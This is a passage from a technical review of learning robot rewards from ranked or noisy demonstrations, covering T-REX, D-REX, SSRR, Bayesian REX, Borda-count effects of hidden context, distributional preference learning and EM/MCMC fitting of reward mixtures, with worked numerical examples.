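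| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. Each score is the best of three training attempts, so we should expect a single attempt to score lower. In at least some games, the ranking did not have to be very accurate. In Beam Rider, workers chose the wrong video more than a third of the time and the policy still did well. In Enduro, where the rankings were slightly worse, the policy was unable to score. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs.

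The games also give mixed evidence about what the network learned. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which had not happened in any demonstration. This is good evidence that the learned trend continued beyond the data. In Pong, the network learned to reward long games without a clear winner. The huge Q*bert score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration.

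Real human play gave similar results. Using ranked games by novices, T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games and failed in the other two, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, where players must find their way through a maze. Later work has used the same loss when a robot can't practise. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from a few ranked trajectories and uses it to label a larger dataset for offline training.

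### Replacing the ranker with noise

On most of the robot tests, T-REX worked about as well when the researchers ranked the runs by when they were produced, assuming the agent improved with practice. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which creates the ranking itself and needs only unranked demonstrations.

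D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. It then runs the copy with increasing noise. At a noise level of 25%, for example, the robot takes a random action a quarter of the time and follows the copied policy otherwise. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX. For each task the researchers generated 100 runs, from ten demonstrations for each Atari game and as few as one for the simulated robots.

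The method assumes that the copied policy is better than random behaviour and that it gets worse as noise increases. If so, whatever becomes more common with noise is probably bad, and whatever stays equally common is probably irrelevant. In the tested tasks, average performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. On HalfCheetah, the best demonstration earned a true reward of 188 and D-REX earned 973. On Hopper, D-REX improved on the best demonstration's 1,168 with a score of 2,072, but its results varied widely between runs and GAIL reached 2,700. The score rose from 2,216 to 7,220 in Beam Rider but fell from 14 to −9.5 in Pong. In every game except Pong, D-REX also outscored an agent trained to earn one point for every step it survived, so it had generally learned more than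 a preference for staying alive.

D-REX ranks runs by how much noise they contain, and such rankings don't easily separate a demonstrator's skill from their habits. Random actions make the arm jerk about, so the noisier, lower-ranked runs are less slow and smooth. As with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, D-REX may therefore treat a cautious user's slow movements as part of the goal. A person could correct this by ranking a faster run first, but D-REX doesn't use human rankings.

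The harm also depends on when the noise occurs. A random movement does little while the arm crosses empty space, but the same movement above a full shelf may knock the fruit off. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, raise this problem and add that random noise may not produce every kind of bad behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a competing method, likewise warns that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks.

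### Measuring how performance falls

Even when the order is right, D-REX ignores how much noise separates two runs. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that with three noise levels, the loss is lowest when the middle run's total reward is exactly halfway between the other two. If the other two runs had 0% and 100% noise, the middle run would therefore get the same reward whether it had 1% noise or 50%. The proof assumes that each total can be chosen freely. A real network is more constrained, because a run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as one with none, but the loss still pushes the network in the wrong direction.

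The same researchers measured the true relationship in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. An S-shaped curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81% under D-REX's assumption. The curve's position and steepness differed between tasks, so an algorithm has to estimate them for each task without seeing the true reward.

Their method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), begins with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a rough reward function and a policy together from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve $\sigma(\eta)$ to the scores, where $\eta$ is the noise level. The curve smooths out errors in individual scores. A new network then learns a reward whose total for each run matches the curve, by minimising

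$$\left(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t) - \sigma(\eta)\right)^2$$

averaged over all the runs. Reinforcement learning on this second reward produces the final policy. To make the rough reward more reliable on bad runs, the researchers also added noise while training it, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL.

| Simulated robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
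| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For each method, the researchers trained five reward functions and used the one that best matched the true reward. This choice isn't possible on a task where the true reward is unknown, so the table overstates how well both methods would do there.

SSRR's advantage over D-REX had different causes on different robots. On Hopper, both methods learned rewards that barely correlated with the true reward when they used runs from a cloned policy. With runs from Noisy-AIRL, the correlations rose to 0.88 for D-REX and 0.94 for SSRR, so most of the improvement came from better data. On Ant, runs from Noisy-AIRL gave correlations of 0.20 for D-REX and 0.97 for SSRR, which suggests that fitting the curve mattered much more there.

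Chen and colleagues also taught a physical robot arm to hit a topspin shot in table tennis. They guided the arm through five mediocre strokes, then added smooth disturbances to its joint speeds at nine levels, because they could not use completely random speed commands on the real arm. The SSRR policy succeeded on 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for the adversarial method alone. Over ten successful shots, the ball travelled 32% faster on average than in the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also claim 40% more topspin, but the ball's downward acceleration, which they used to measure spin, rose by 14%. These figures need not conflict, because the acceleration includes gravity.

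The T-REX and D-REX experiments were all simulated, so this test on a real robot is stronger evidence, but it covers one stroke against a ball feeder with fixed settings. It also compares the policy with the average demonstration, and ball speed varied so much between the five demonstrations that the fastest may have been about as fast as the policy's average shot.

### When faster stops being better

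The tray example shows how the argument can fail even when every ranking is correct. Suppose the user's true reward for travelling at speed $v$ is $10v - 5v^2$, because the cups start to slide above a certain speed. The three ranked runs, at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second, are then worth 1.8, 3.2 and 4.2 points. A reward that increases with speed puts them in the right order, but a robot that maximises it will travel at its top speed. If that is 1 metre per second, the robot earns 5 points and beats every ranked run, but if it is 2, the robot earns 0, less than the slowest run.

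The ranked runs barely distinguish these possibilities. With a very large number of answers, the robot might detect that the gaps are shrinking, since under the Bradley–Terry model the user would reverse the two slower runs 20% of the time and the two faster ones 27% of the time. Ranking just one run at 1.6 metres per second would help much more. That run is worth 3.2 points, so the user would usually rank it below the run at 0.6, and the robot would learn that it can go too fast.

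In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a similar failure in a simulated feeding task, where the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. More training can also strengthen good and bad behaviour together. When *CriticHack* (2026) optimised a robot policy on a reward from *Robometer* (2026), a model trained partly on comparisons of trajectories, the robot completed its task more often but also handled the wrong object more often.

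The D-REX paper gives a condition under which a learned policy is guaranteed to beat the average demonstration:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the average demonstration. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the learned policy's features differ from the best policy's, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they leave more room for improvement.

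The condition is still very demanding. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and demonstrations 10 points below the best policy, the error in the learned reward must be below 0.05 points at every state, even if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero. That includes states no demonstration reached, so the theorem assumes that the trend continues there. It explains when extrapolation works, but a user can't use it to predict whether extrapolation will work on a new task.

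Brown and colleagues also show that rankings can narrow down the reward quickly. Each comparison rules out the weights that would reverse it, and if comparisons ruled out weights at random, seven would eliminate 99% of the possibilities. But comparisons from similar runs rule out many of the same weights. In the tray example, if the reward is linear in speed, all three pairs show only that its weight is positive. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a one-step problem in which every reward that best fits the T-REX objective leads to a poor choice, so fitting the rankings as well as possible does not guarantee good behaviour.

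### Keeping many candidate rewards

A robot would be safer if it could detect when the rankings support several different conclusions about a new behaviour. T-REX can't, because it produces a single estimate of the reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which draws many candidate rewards from the posterior.

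Bayesian REX first trains a network to summarise each game screen as 64 features, then freezes that network to avoid computing a posterior over all of its weights. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm adds up each demonstration's features once, and can then check a candidate against the rankings with a few multiplications. It generated 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours of training per candidate on a powerful graphics processor.

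To evaluate a policy, the algorithm runs it, averages its total features, and calculates its reward under every candidate reward function. The mean of these rewards is the predicted performance. The 5th percentile is a cautious lower bound, since 95% of the candidates give the policy at least that much reward.

The lower bound exposed a useless policy in Beam Rider. The policy never does anything, so it scores zero, but it survives until the game times out after 99,994 steps. Its mean predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that actually played, but its lower bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5. The candidate reward functions disagree about the value of an idle step, and the disagreement adds up over nearly 100,000 steps.

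Breakout was harder. The researchers compared a partly trained policy, a policy trained on the most probable candidate reward, and one that never released the ball. They then added two runs to the ranking, placing a good run from the second policy above the twelve original demonstrations and an idle run from the third below them.

| Policy | True score | Lower bound before | Lower bound after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
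| Partly trained | 41 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

Before the extra rankings, the bound made the best policy look far riskier than doing nothing. The best original demonstration had scored only 32, so the candidates were based on little evidence about play that cleared the upper rows of bricks. Any method that penalises unfamiliar behaviour has this problem, because a policy that greatly outperforms its demonstrations will often look unfamiliar. Two more ranked runs corrected the order here, but someone had to watch them and know which was better.

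The bound can also be too optimistic, because it covers only the rewards that the features can express. If speed is the only feature in the tray example, then after enough rankings nearly every candidate will give higher rewards to higher speeds, and the lower bound will favour 2 metres per second. Adding speed squared as a feature would let the candidates differ on speeds above 0.6 metres per second, and the user could then see the risk from the bound before the cups start to slide.

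## What it means for preferences to have several modes

The candidate rewards in Bayesian REX are guesses about a single reward function, and enough well-chosen rankings will narrow them down. But if half the rankers want the banana on the top shelf and half want it on the bottom one, we can't learn which shelf is right from any number of rankings.

A mode is one of several distinct reward functions that generate the rankings in a dataset. Myers and colleagues assume $M$ modes, each with its own list of weights $\omega_m$. Mode $m$ accounts for a share $\alpha_m$ of the rankings, and the shares add up to 1. The algorithm receives each ranking but not the mode it came from.

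### Where modes come from

The most obvious source of several modes is different people, like the two users who disagree about the shelves. One person can also have several modes. Myers and colleagues give the example of a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. If this driver ranks some clips on a quiet Sunday and others while late for work, the two sets of rankings will conflict, even though each set is internally consistent.

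Modes also appear when one dataset mixes different tasks. In a user study with LunarLander, Myers and colleagues gave participants one of two instructions with each query: land softly on the pad, or stay in the air as long as possible. The algorithm received the rankings without the instructions. A gentle landing that ends the flight early should rank high under the first instruction and low under the second.

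Labelling each ranking with its mode would solve the problem, but this is often impractical. Rankings are easy to sort by preferred shelf, but the line between timid and aggressive driving is much harder to draw. Learning a separate reward for each person leaves less data for each one and still mixes a driver's hurried answers with their relaxed ones. The algorithm can also use the circumstances if it can observe them. For example, *MiCRo* (2025), a method for language models, lets the share of each reward function depend on the user's prompt.

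### One weight for two groups

Suppose 60% of rankers give speed a weight of +2 and the other 40% give it −2. They compare a fast run with a slow one that differs by one unit of speed and in nothing else. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rankers in the larger group pick the fast run 88.1% of the time, and those in the smaller group pick it 11.9% of the time. Overall, the fast run wins

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.119 = 0.576$$

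of the comparisons. The single weight that fits this result is $\ln(0.576 / 0.424) \approx 0.31$. It describes someone who slightly prefers speed, and nobody in the data is like that.

A robot that maximises this reward will still travel as fast as it can, because any positive weight on speed has that effect when the reward depends on nothing else. The smaller group therefore gets the behaviour it likes least. If the two groups were the same size, the weight would be zero and speed would not affect the reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cancellation in policy training, where averaging contradictory reward functions can leave the learner with no reward.

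A small weight on speed also lets minor features decide what the robot does. Suppose every ranker gives 0.5 points for a secure grip, so speed matters four times as much to them. There are now four kinds of run, fast or slow and secure or loose. The best single reward for comparisons of all possible pairs gives speed a weight of about 0.31 and a secure grip about 0.36. If the robot can go fast only with a loose grip, it will go slowly. Yet the rankers would pick the fast, loose run over the slow, secure one 52% of the time.

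### Disagreement and its look-alikes

One careless ranker with a true weight of 0.31 would also pick the fast run 57.6% of the time, so this comparison can't distinguish disagreement from random error. Asking each ranker twice would help, because rankers from the two groups would repeat their answer 79% of the time, compared with 51% for the careless ranker. Longer rankings would also help. Given three runs spaced one unit apart in speed, the two groups would put the middle one first only 12% of the time, compared with 32% for the careless ranker.

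With real data, the first hint of several modes is often that a reward model predicts badly. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) suggests that low accuracy on new votes may be a sign of several types of user. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that none of its methods predicted crowd-sourced preferences well on simulated control tasks. It suggests several modes as the likely reason, but careless answers could have had the same effect.

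*PrefMoE* (2026) offers better evidence, from an experiment that fixed the number of comparisons and varied the number of annotators. With ten annotators, a model with a single shared encoder did about as well as PrefMoE, which uses several expert networks. With 100 annotators, the single-encoder model fell well behind. A method that filters out mislabelled comparisons also got worse, which makes sense if many of the conflicting labels were not mistakes. The larger pool may also have included more careless people, so differing preferences may not explain the whole effect.

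A nonlinear reward function can have two peaks even when the preferences have only one mode. Bıyık gives the example of a car turning left while a truck hides an approaching car. An aggressive driver speeds up and completes the turn in time, a timid driver brakes hard, and a driver who does something in between may crash. One person might prefer both the aggressive and the timid manoeuvre to the one in between, and a single nonlinear reward function can express this. But apart from random errors, that person will always rank the same manoeuvre first. If many rankings in the dataset put the aggressive manoeuvre first and many others put the timid one first, modelling them requires two reward functions.

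A person who balances several objectives also has only one mode, as long as the balance stays the same. The first banana user cares about both the shelf and falling fruit, and one weighted sum covers both. Several modes appear when people weight the same objectives differently. *LEMUR* (2026) tested this with two simulated teachers and a simulated running robot. The teachers' weights on two objectives were 60:40 and 40:60 at first, and 90:10 and 10:90 in the hardest test. With a separate reward model for each teacher, the robot always improved on random behaviour by over 90% as much as it did when trained on the true rewards. This approach requires knowing which teacher gave each answer.

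More data reduce a learner's uncertainty but not the disagreement between people. After 10,000 comparisons in the speed example, a Bayesian learner that assumes a single weight would have a posterior centred near 0.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, even though no ranker has that weight.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the ranker is, whether they are in a hurry and which instruction they received. Hidden context is broader than modes because it also includes random lapses.

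They prove that when hidden context affects pairwise comparisons, a fitted Bradley–Terry reward puts the options in order of their Borda count. This is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. The Borda count of a trajectory $a$ is its average chance of winning against the trajectories in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b).$$

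Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of answers that prefer $a$ to $b$, and a trajectory compared with itself counts as half a win.

The proof is short. At the best fit, no change to a single trajectory's reward can improve the likelihood. This requires each trajectory's predicted wins to equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(a) - \hat R(b))}} = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b).$$

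The right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of trajectories. The left side increases with $\hat R(a)$, so a trajectory with more wins must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation back to Zermelo.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use three options to show that the Borda order can differ from the order by average utility, where utility is how much an option is worth to a person. Their example amounts to three groups of rankers who never make mistakes. The last row shows the rewards that a Bradley–Terry fit would give, with C set to zero.

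| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility for 60% of rankers | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of rankers | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of rankers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

Run A has by far the highest average and beats each of the other runs 60% of the time, but the fitted reward puts B first because B beats C 90% of the time. A is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count may not select such an option. Some developers of language models first replace the answers for each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this leads to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts the contests an option wins and would put run A first.

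The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. The largest group values A at 10 points, but the result would be the same if they valued A at 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather read about something else than a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

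The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best falsely ranked B last, A would win. The winner also depends on which trajectories are ranked. Adding two trajectories almost identical to B would put A ahead without anyone changing their mind, because most people would rank A above both.

The theorem assumes unlimited pairwise comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward that can be set independently for each trajectory. A linear reward fitted to limited data will follow the Borda order only roughly. A reward fitted to full rankings with Plackett–Luce need not follow it at all, but it still assigns a single value to each trajectory.

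Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches average utility when hidden context shifts the utility of each run independently and with the same distribution. When preferences have several modes, the shifts are not independent, because someone who likes one fast run more than the average person does will probably like other fast runs more too.

No algorithm can always determine from comparisons which run has the higher average value. Suppose everyone values run A at 0, while half of the rankers value run B at 3 and the other half at −1, for an average of 1. In a second population, half value B at 1 and the other half at −3, for an average of −1. Rankers who never err split evenly between A and B in both populations. If they made errors as in the Bradley–Terry model, B would win 61% of the time in the first population and 39% in the second, but using that difference requires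 trusting the model of their errors.

### A range of rewards for each option

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each option a distribution of utilities instead of one number. In the simpler version, this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$. The probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

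where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other version spreads probability over a fixed list of values, so it can represent an option that people either love or hate. Both learn by maximising the probability of the observed answers. An option that divides people should get a wide distribution, which stays wide however much data the algorithm receives.

The first test of the method used options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equaled its number. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, while the new method correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

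They then used comparisons of chatbot responses, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The original prompts revealed which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data using the opposite criterion, which made the conflict stronger than in the original dataset. With the normal version of the method, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data, so the method detected the conflict without being given the two criteria.

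The final test used 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. The two distributional models did worse, at 30% and 32%, when each response was scored by the average of its distribution. Scoring by the bottom 1% of the distribution instead lowered their rates to 20% and 13%. With this scoring, their accuracy at judging helpfulness was only about two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

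For a robot, one weakness is that the distributions don't record which opinions are held by the same user. Suppose a robot makes two runs to the top shelf, one clean and one that knocks fruit to the floor. All users prefer the clean run, but they disagree about how good both runs are because they value reaching the top shelf differently. The method treats the two utilities as independent, so wide distributions push its predicted probability that a user prefers the clean run towards 50%. A mixture of reward functions avoids this because each mode is a single reward function that scores both runs.

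### When one reward is enough

Sometimes people want a single compromise. A robot in a shared corridor can't go quickly for one person and slowly for someone walking beside them. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) deals with such conflicts between users of the same robot. A manufacturer may not be able to maintain a separate policy for every customer, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) studies how to serve a population with a limited number of policies. If people mostly agree, as PrefMoE's ten annotators seem to have, splitting the data between several reward functions may not be worthwhile.

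A good compromise exists when some behaviour falls only slightly short of what each person likes best. Suppose one person wants the robot to travel at 0.4 metres per second and another at 0.8, and each person's loss in points is 10 times the square of the difference between the robot's speed and the one they prefer. At 0.6 metres per second, each loses 0.4 points, for a total of 0.8. At either person's preferred speed, the other loses 1.6 points, so choosing 0.6 halves the total loss.

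In other tasks, the middle is the worst choice. In the left turn, it may cause a crash. In the banana task, the middle shelf lies between the two users' favourites, but choosing it could leave fruit on the floor, and both users would rather have the banana on the other's favourite shelf.

If the trajectories include a good compromise, the Borda count tends to favour it. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule rewards broad acceptability over strong support from part of the population, and mention the classic criticism that this favours bland options. Run B in the table is such a compromise. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of rankers rank A last, so someone who wants the robot to serve few people badly could reasonably choose B.

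Choosing A because of its higher average reward assumes that a point of reward means the same to every ranker. Rankings can't establish this, because a ranker who answers carefully looks the same as one with strong preferences. Averaging the fitted rewards would therefore give careful rankers more influence.

Even someone who wants a compromise has reason to learn the modes first. With the separate reward functions and their shares, they can calculate which run has the highest Borda count, which has the highest average and which is best for the worst-off group. They can't calculate any of these from a single weight of 0.31 on speed, because that weight could come from two groups with opposite preferences or from people who hardly care about speed.

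## Fitting a mixture of reward functions

Rankings are not labeled with the reward function that produced them, so an algorithm has to learn the reward functions and the share of rankings that comes from each at the same time. Myers and colleagues do this by extending the Plackett–Luce model from one reward function to several.

### The model

Each mode $m$ has a linear reward, $R_m(\xi) = \omega_m^\top \Phi(\xi)$, and a share $\alpha_m$. A ranking then comes about in two steps. Chance picks a mode, with probability $\alpha_m$ for mode $m$, and the ranker orders the $K$ clips by repeated choice, using that mode's reward for every pick. If $P(x \mid R_m)$ is the Plackett–Luce probability of a ranking $x$ under the reward of mode $m$, the probability of $x$ under the whole mixture is

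$$P(x) = \alpha_1 P(x \mid R_1) + \dots + \alpha_M P(x \mid R_M).$$

The banana task with two modes has 27 unknown numbers: thirteen weights for each mode and the share of one mode, which determines the other's.

The formula averages the probabilities of whole rankings rather than single picks, because the ranker doesn't change modes halfway through a ranking. Take three runs, A, B and C. Mode 1 produces 60% of the rankings and gives the runs 2, 1 and 0 points, while mode 2 produces the other 40% and gives them 0, 1 and 2. The order ABC has probability 0.486 under mode 1 and 0.024 under mode 2, so its probability under the mixture is

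$$0.6 \times 0.486 + 0.4 \times 0.024 = 0.301.$$

In the mixture, a ranker's first pick helps predict the later ones. Overall, rankers put B above C 55% of the time, but those who pick A first do so 69% of the time. Under a single Plackett–Luce model, picking A first would not change the chance that B beats C. If the ranker drew a new mode before each pick, the ranking A, B, C would be less likely than under the mixture, with a probability of only 0.238.

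### Which mode produced a ranking?

If the rewards and shares are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a ranking came from mode 1. This probability is mode 1's term in the sum divided by the whole sum. For ABC, it is 0.292 / 0.301 = 0.968.

| Order | Probability under mode 1 | Probability under mode 2 | Chance that it came from mode 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.024 | 0.968 |
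| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.029 | 0.917 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.066 | 0.803 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.179 | 0.356 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.216 | 0.169 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.486 | 0.069 |

The single comparison "A over C" gives mode 1 a probability of 0.917. The order BAC gives the same probability because both modes are equally likely to put B first.

In this example, the best guess about the mode depends only on whether A or C ranks higher, so a full ranking doesn't improve it. The guess is right 88% of the time with either kind of question. But the full ranking does show how much to trust each guess. A learner can rely heavily on ABC when it estimates mode 1's reward, and should rely less on ACB.

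### Expectation-maximisation

A learner needs the reward functions to assign each ranking to one of them, but it also needs those assignments to estimate the reward functions. Expectation-maximisation (EM) deals with this by alternating between assignment and estimation. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) used EM to sort unlabelled demonstrations by the reward function behind them, and the same procedure works for rankings.

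The algorithm begins with guesses for the rewards and shares. In the E-step, it calculates the probability $\gamma_{tm}$ that ranking $t$ came from mode $m$, as in the table. In the M-step, it treats these probabilities as fractional memberships. Each mode's new share is its average membership, and its new weights maximise the log-likelihood of the rankings, with ranking $t$ counted $\gamma_{tm}$ times:

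$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma_{tm}, \qquad \omega_m = \arg\max_{\omega} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma_{tm} \log P(x^{(t)} \mid \omega).$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the order given in response to query $t$. If the data were one ABC and one CBA, the first E-step would give ABC a membership of 0.968 in mode 1 and CBA a membership of 0.069, and the M-step would change mode 1's share from 0.6 to 0.519. The algorithm then repeats both steps with the new values until they converge.

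With linear rewards, each M-step is as easy as fitting a single reward function, but fitting the whole mixture is harder because its log-likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may stop at a low one. If both modes start with the same reward weights, EM splits every ranking between them in the same proportions, so the M-step gives them the same weights again and they never separate. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues therefore start from random weights. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on language models, starts from random variations on the ordinary single-reward estimate. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, first group demonstrations with similar features and start EM from those groups.

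Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested EM on a five-by-five grid with puddles between the start and the goal. Five demonstrations came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm sorted all twelve sensibly. It gave one ambiguous path by the second expert a 30% chance of coming from the first. In a driving simulation with four styles, from careful driving to deliberately hitting every car, keeping the styles separate worked much better than treating all the demonstrations as one driver's.

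### Sampling many possible mixtures

EM returns one mixture and no measure of how uncertain it is. Myers and colleagues need that uncertainty to choose their next query by information gain, so they work with the whole posterior:

$$P(\omega, \alpha \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\omega)\, P(\alpha) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x^{(t)} \mid Q^{(t)}, \omega, \alpha),$$

where $Q^{(t)}$ is the set of clips in query $t$. Every reward weight has the same normal prior as in the model with one reward function. The shares have a uniform prior, so with two modes a 90:10 split is as plausible beforehand as an even one.

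Turning the right-hand side into probabilities would require an integral over all 27 unknowns. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids this by drawing samples. It starts with some mixture and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the new mixture has a higher posterior density, the algorithm moves to it. If the new density is a fifth of the old one, the algorithm moves with probability one fifth and otherwise stays where it is. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the densities, so the unknown constant cancels. The sequence of mixtures is called a chain, and after enough steps it visits mixtures in proportion to their posterior probability.

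Myers and colleagues run 100 chains of 200 steps and keep only the last state of each, which gives them 100 candidate mixtures. The usual practice is to run one long chain, discard the beginning, and keep a state at regular intervals, but neighbouring states resemble each other, and a chain can stay around one peak for a long time.

A simple example shows the benefit of running many short chains instead of one long one. It uses two contradictory answers about a pair of trajectories, one in favor of the first trajectory and the other in favor of the second. A mixture of two modes with equal shares and a single feature can explain both answers if one mode has a positive weight and the other a negative one. Either mode can have the positive weight, so there are two equally plausible regions. One chain of 2,000 steps supplied 100 samples, and 100 chains of 20 steps supplied another 100 in total.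 The short chains covered the two regions much more evenly.

This example overstates the benefit, because both regions contain the same pairs of reward functions with the names swapped. A robot using only one region would make the same predictions. Running several chains helps more when the data support different explanations, for instance that the users disagree about shelves or that they disagree about speed.

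Averaging the weights across samples gives misleading results when the modes' names are swapped between samples. If one sample has weights 2 and −2 and another has −2 and 2, the average is zero for both modes. Averaging the predicted probabilities of a ranking avoids this problem, and Myers and colleagues do so when they evaluate predictions. To train policies, they use the single mixture with the highest likelihood.

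Short chains also need enough time to move away from their starting points. Margossian (2021) explains in *Nested R̂* that running thousands of chains in parallel shortens only the sampling phase, and each chain still needs a warm-up. In the banana study, 199 of the 200 steps are warm-up. If the warm-up is too short, chains may stop at the nearest peak, and the number at each peak will then depend on where they started. The standard check, R̂, compares the chains with each other. According to *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (2023), R̂ is always large when the sampling phase is short, even if the final estimate is accurate. Margossian's nested R̂ is designed for many short chains.

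### One reward function against two

Myers and colleagues compared a one-mode model with a two-mode model on 100 simulated pairs of reward functions. They drew the weights and shares from the prior, and the simulated rankers answered 15 random queries of six trajectories each. The error was the squared distance between the learned and true weights, summed over both modes. For the two-mode model, they first used an algorithm to match each learned mode to a true one.

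The two-mode model's error fell as it received more rankings. The single reward's median error stayed roughly constant, and its mean error rose erratically because of pairs whose true weights were far apart.

A single reward can't do well on this measure because it has to match two different lists of weights. With LunarLander's eight features, even the best compromise, halfway between the two lists, would have an average error of 8, while setting every weight to zero would give 16. The result is still informative because more rankings didn't bring the typical single reward any closer to that compromise.

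Myers and colleagues ran a fairer test by predicting new rankings in data from their user studies. Each model learned from 15 random queries and then predicted the rankings for ten more. The score is the average log-likelihood of a ranking, where higher is better. Treating all 720 orders as equally likely would score −6.58.

| Task | Single-reward baseline | Two-mode mixture | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
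| LunarLander | −8.23 | −5.91 | 0.0000006 |
| Fetch | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

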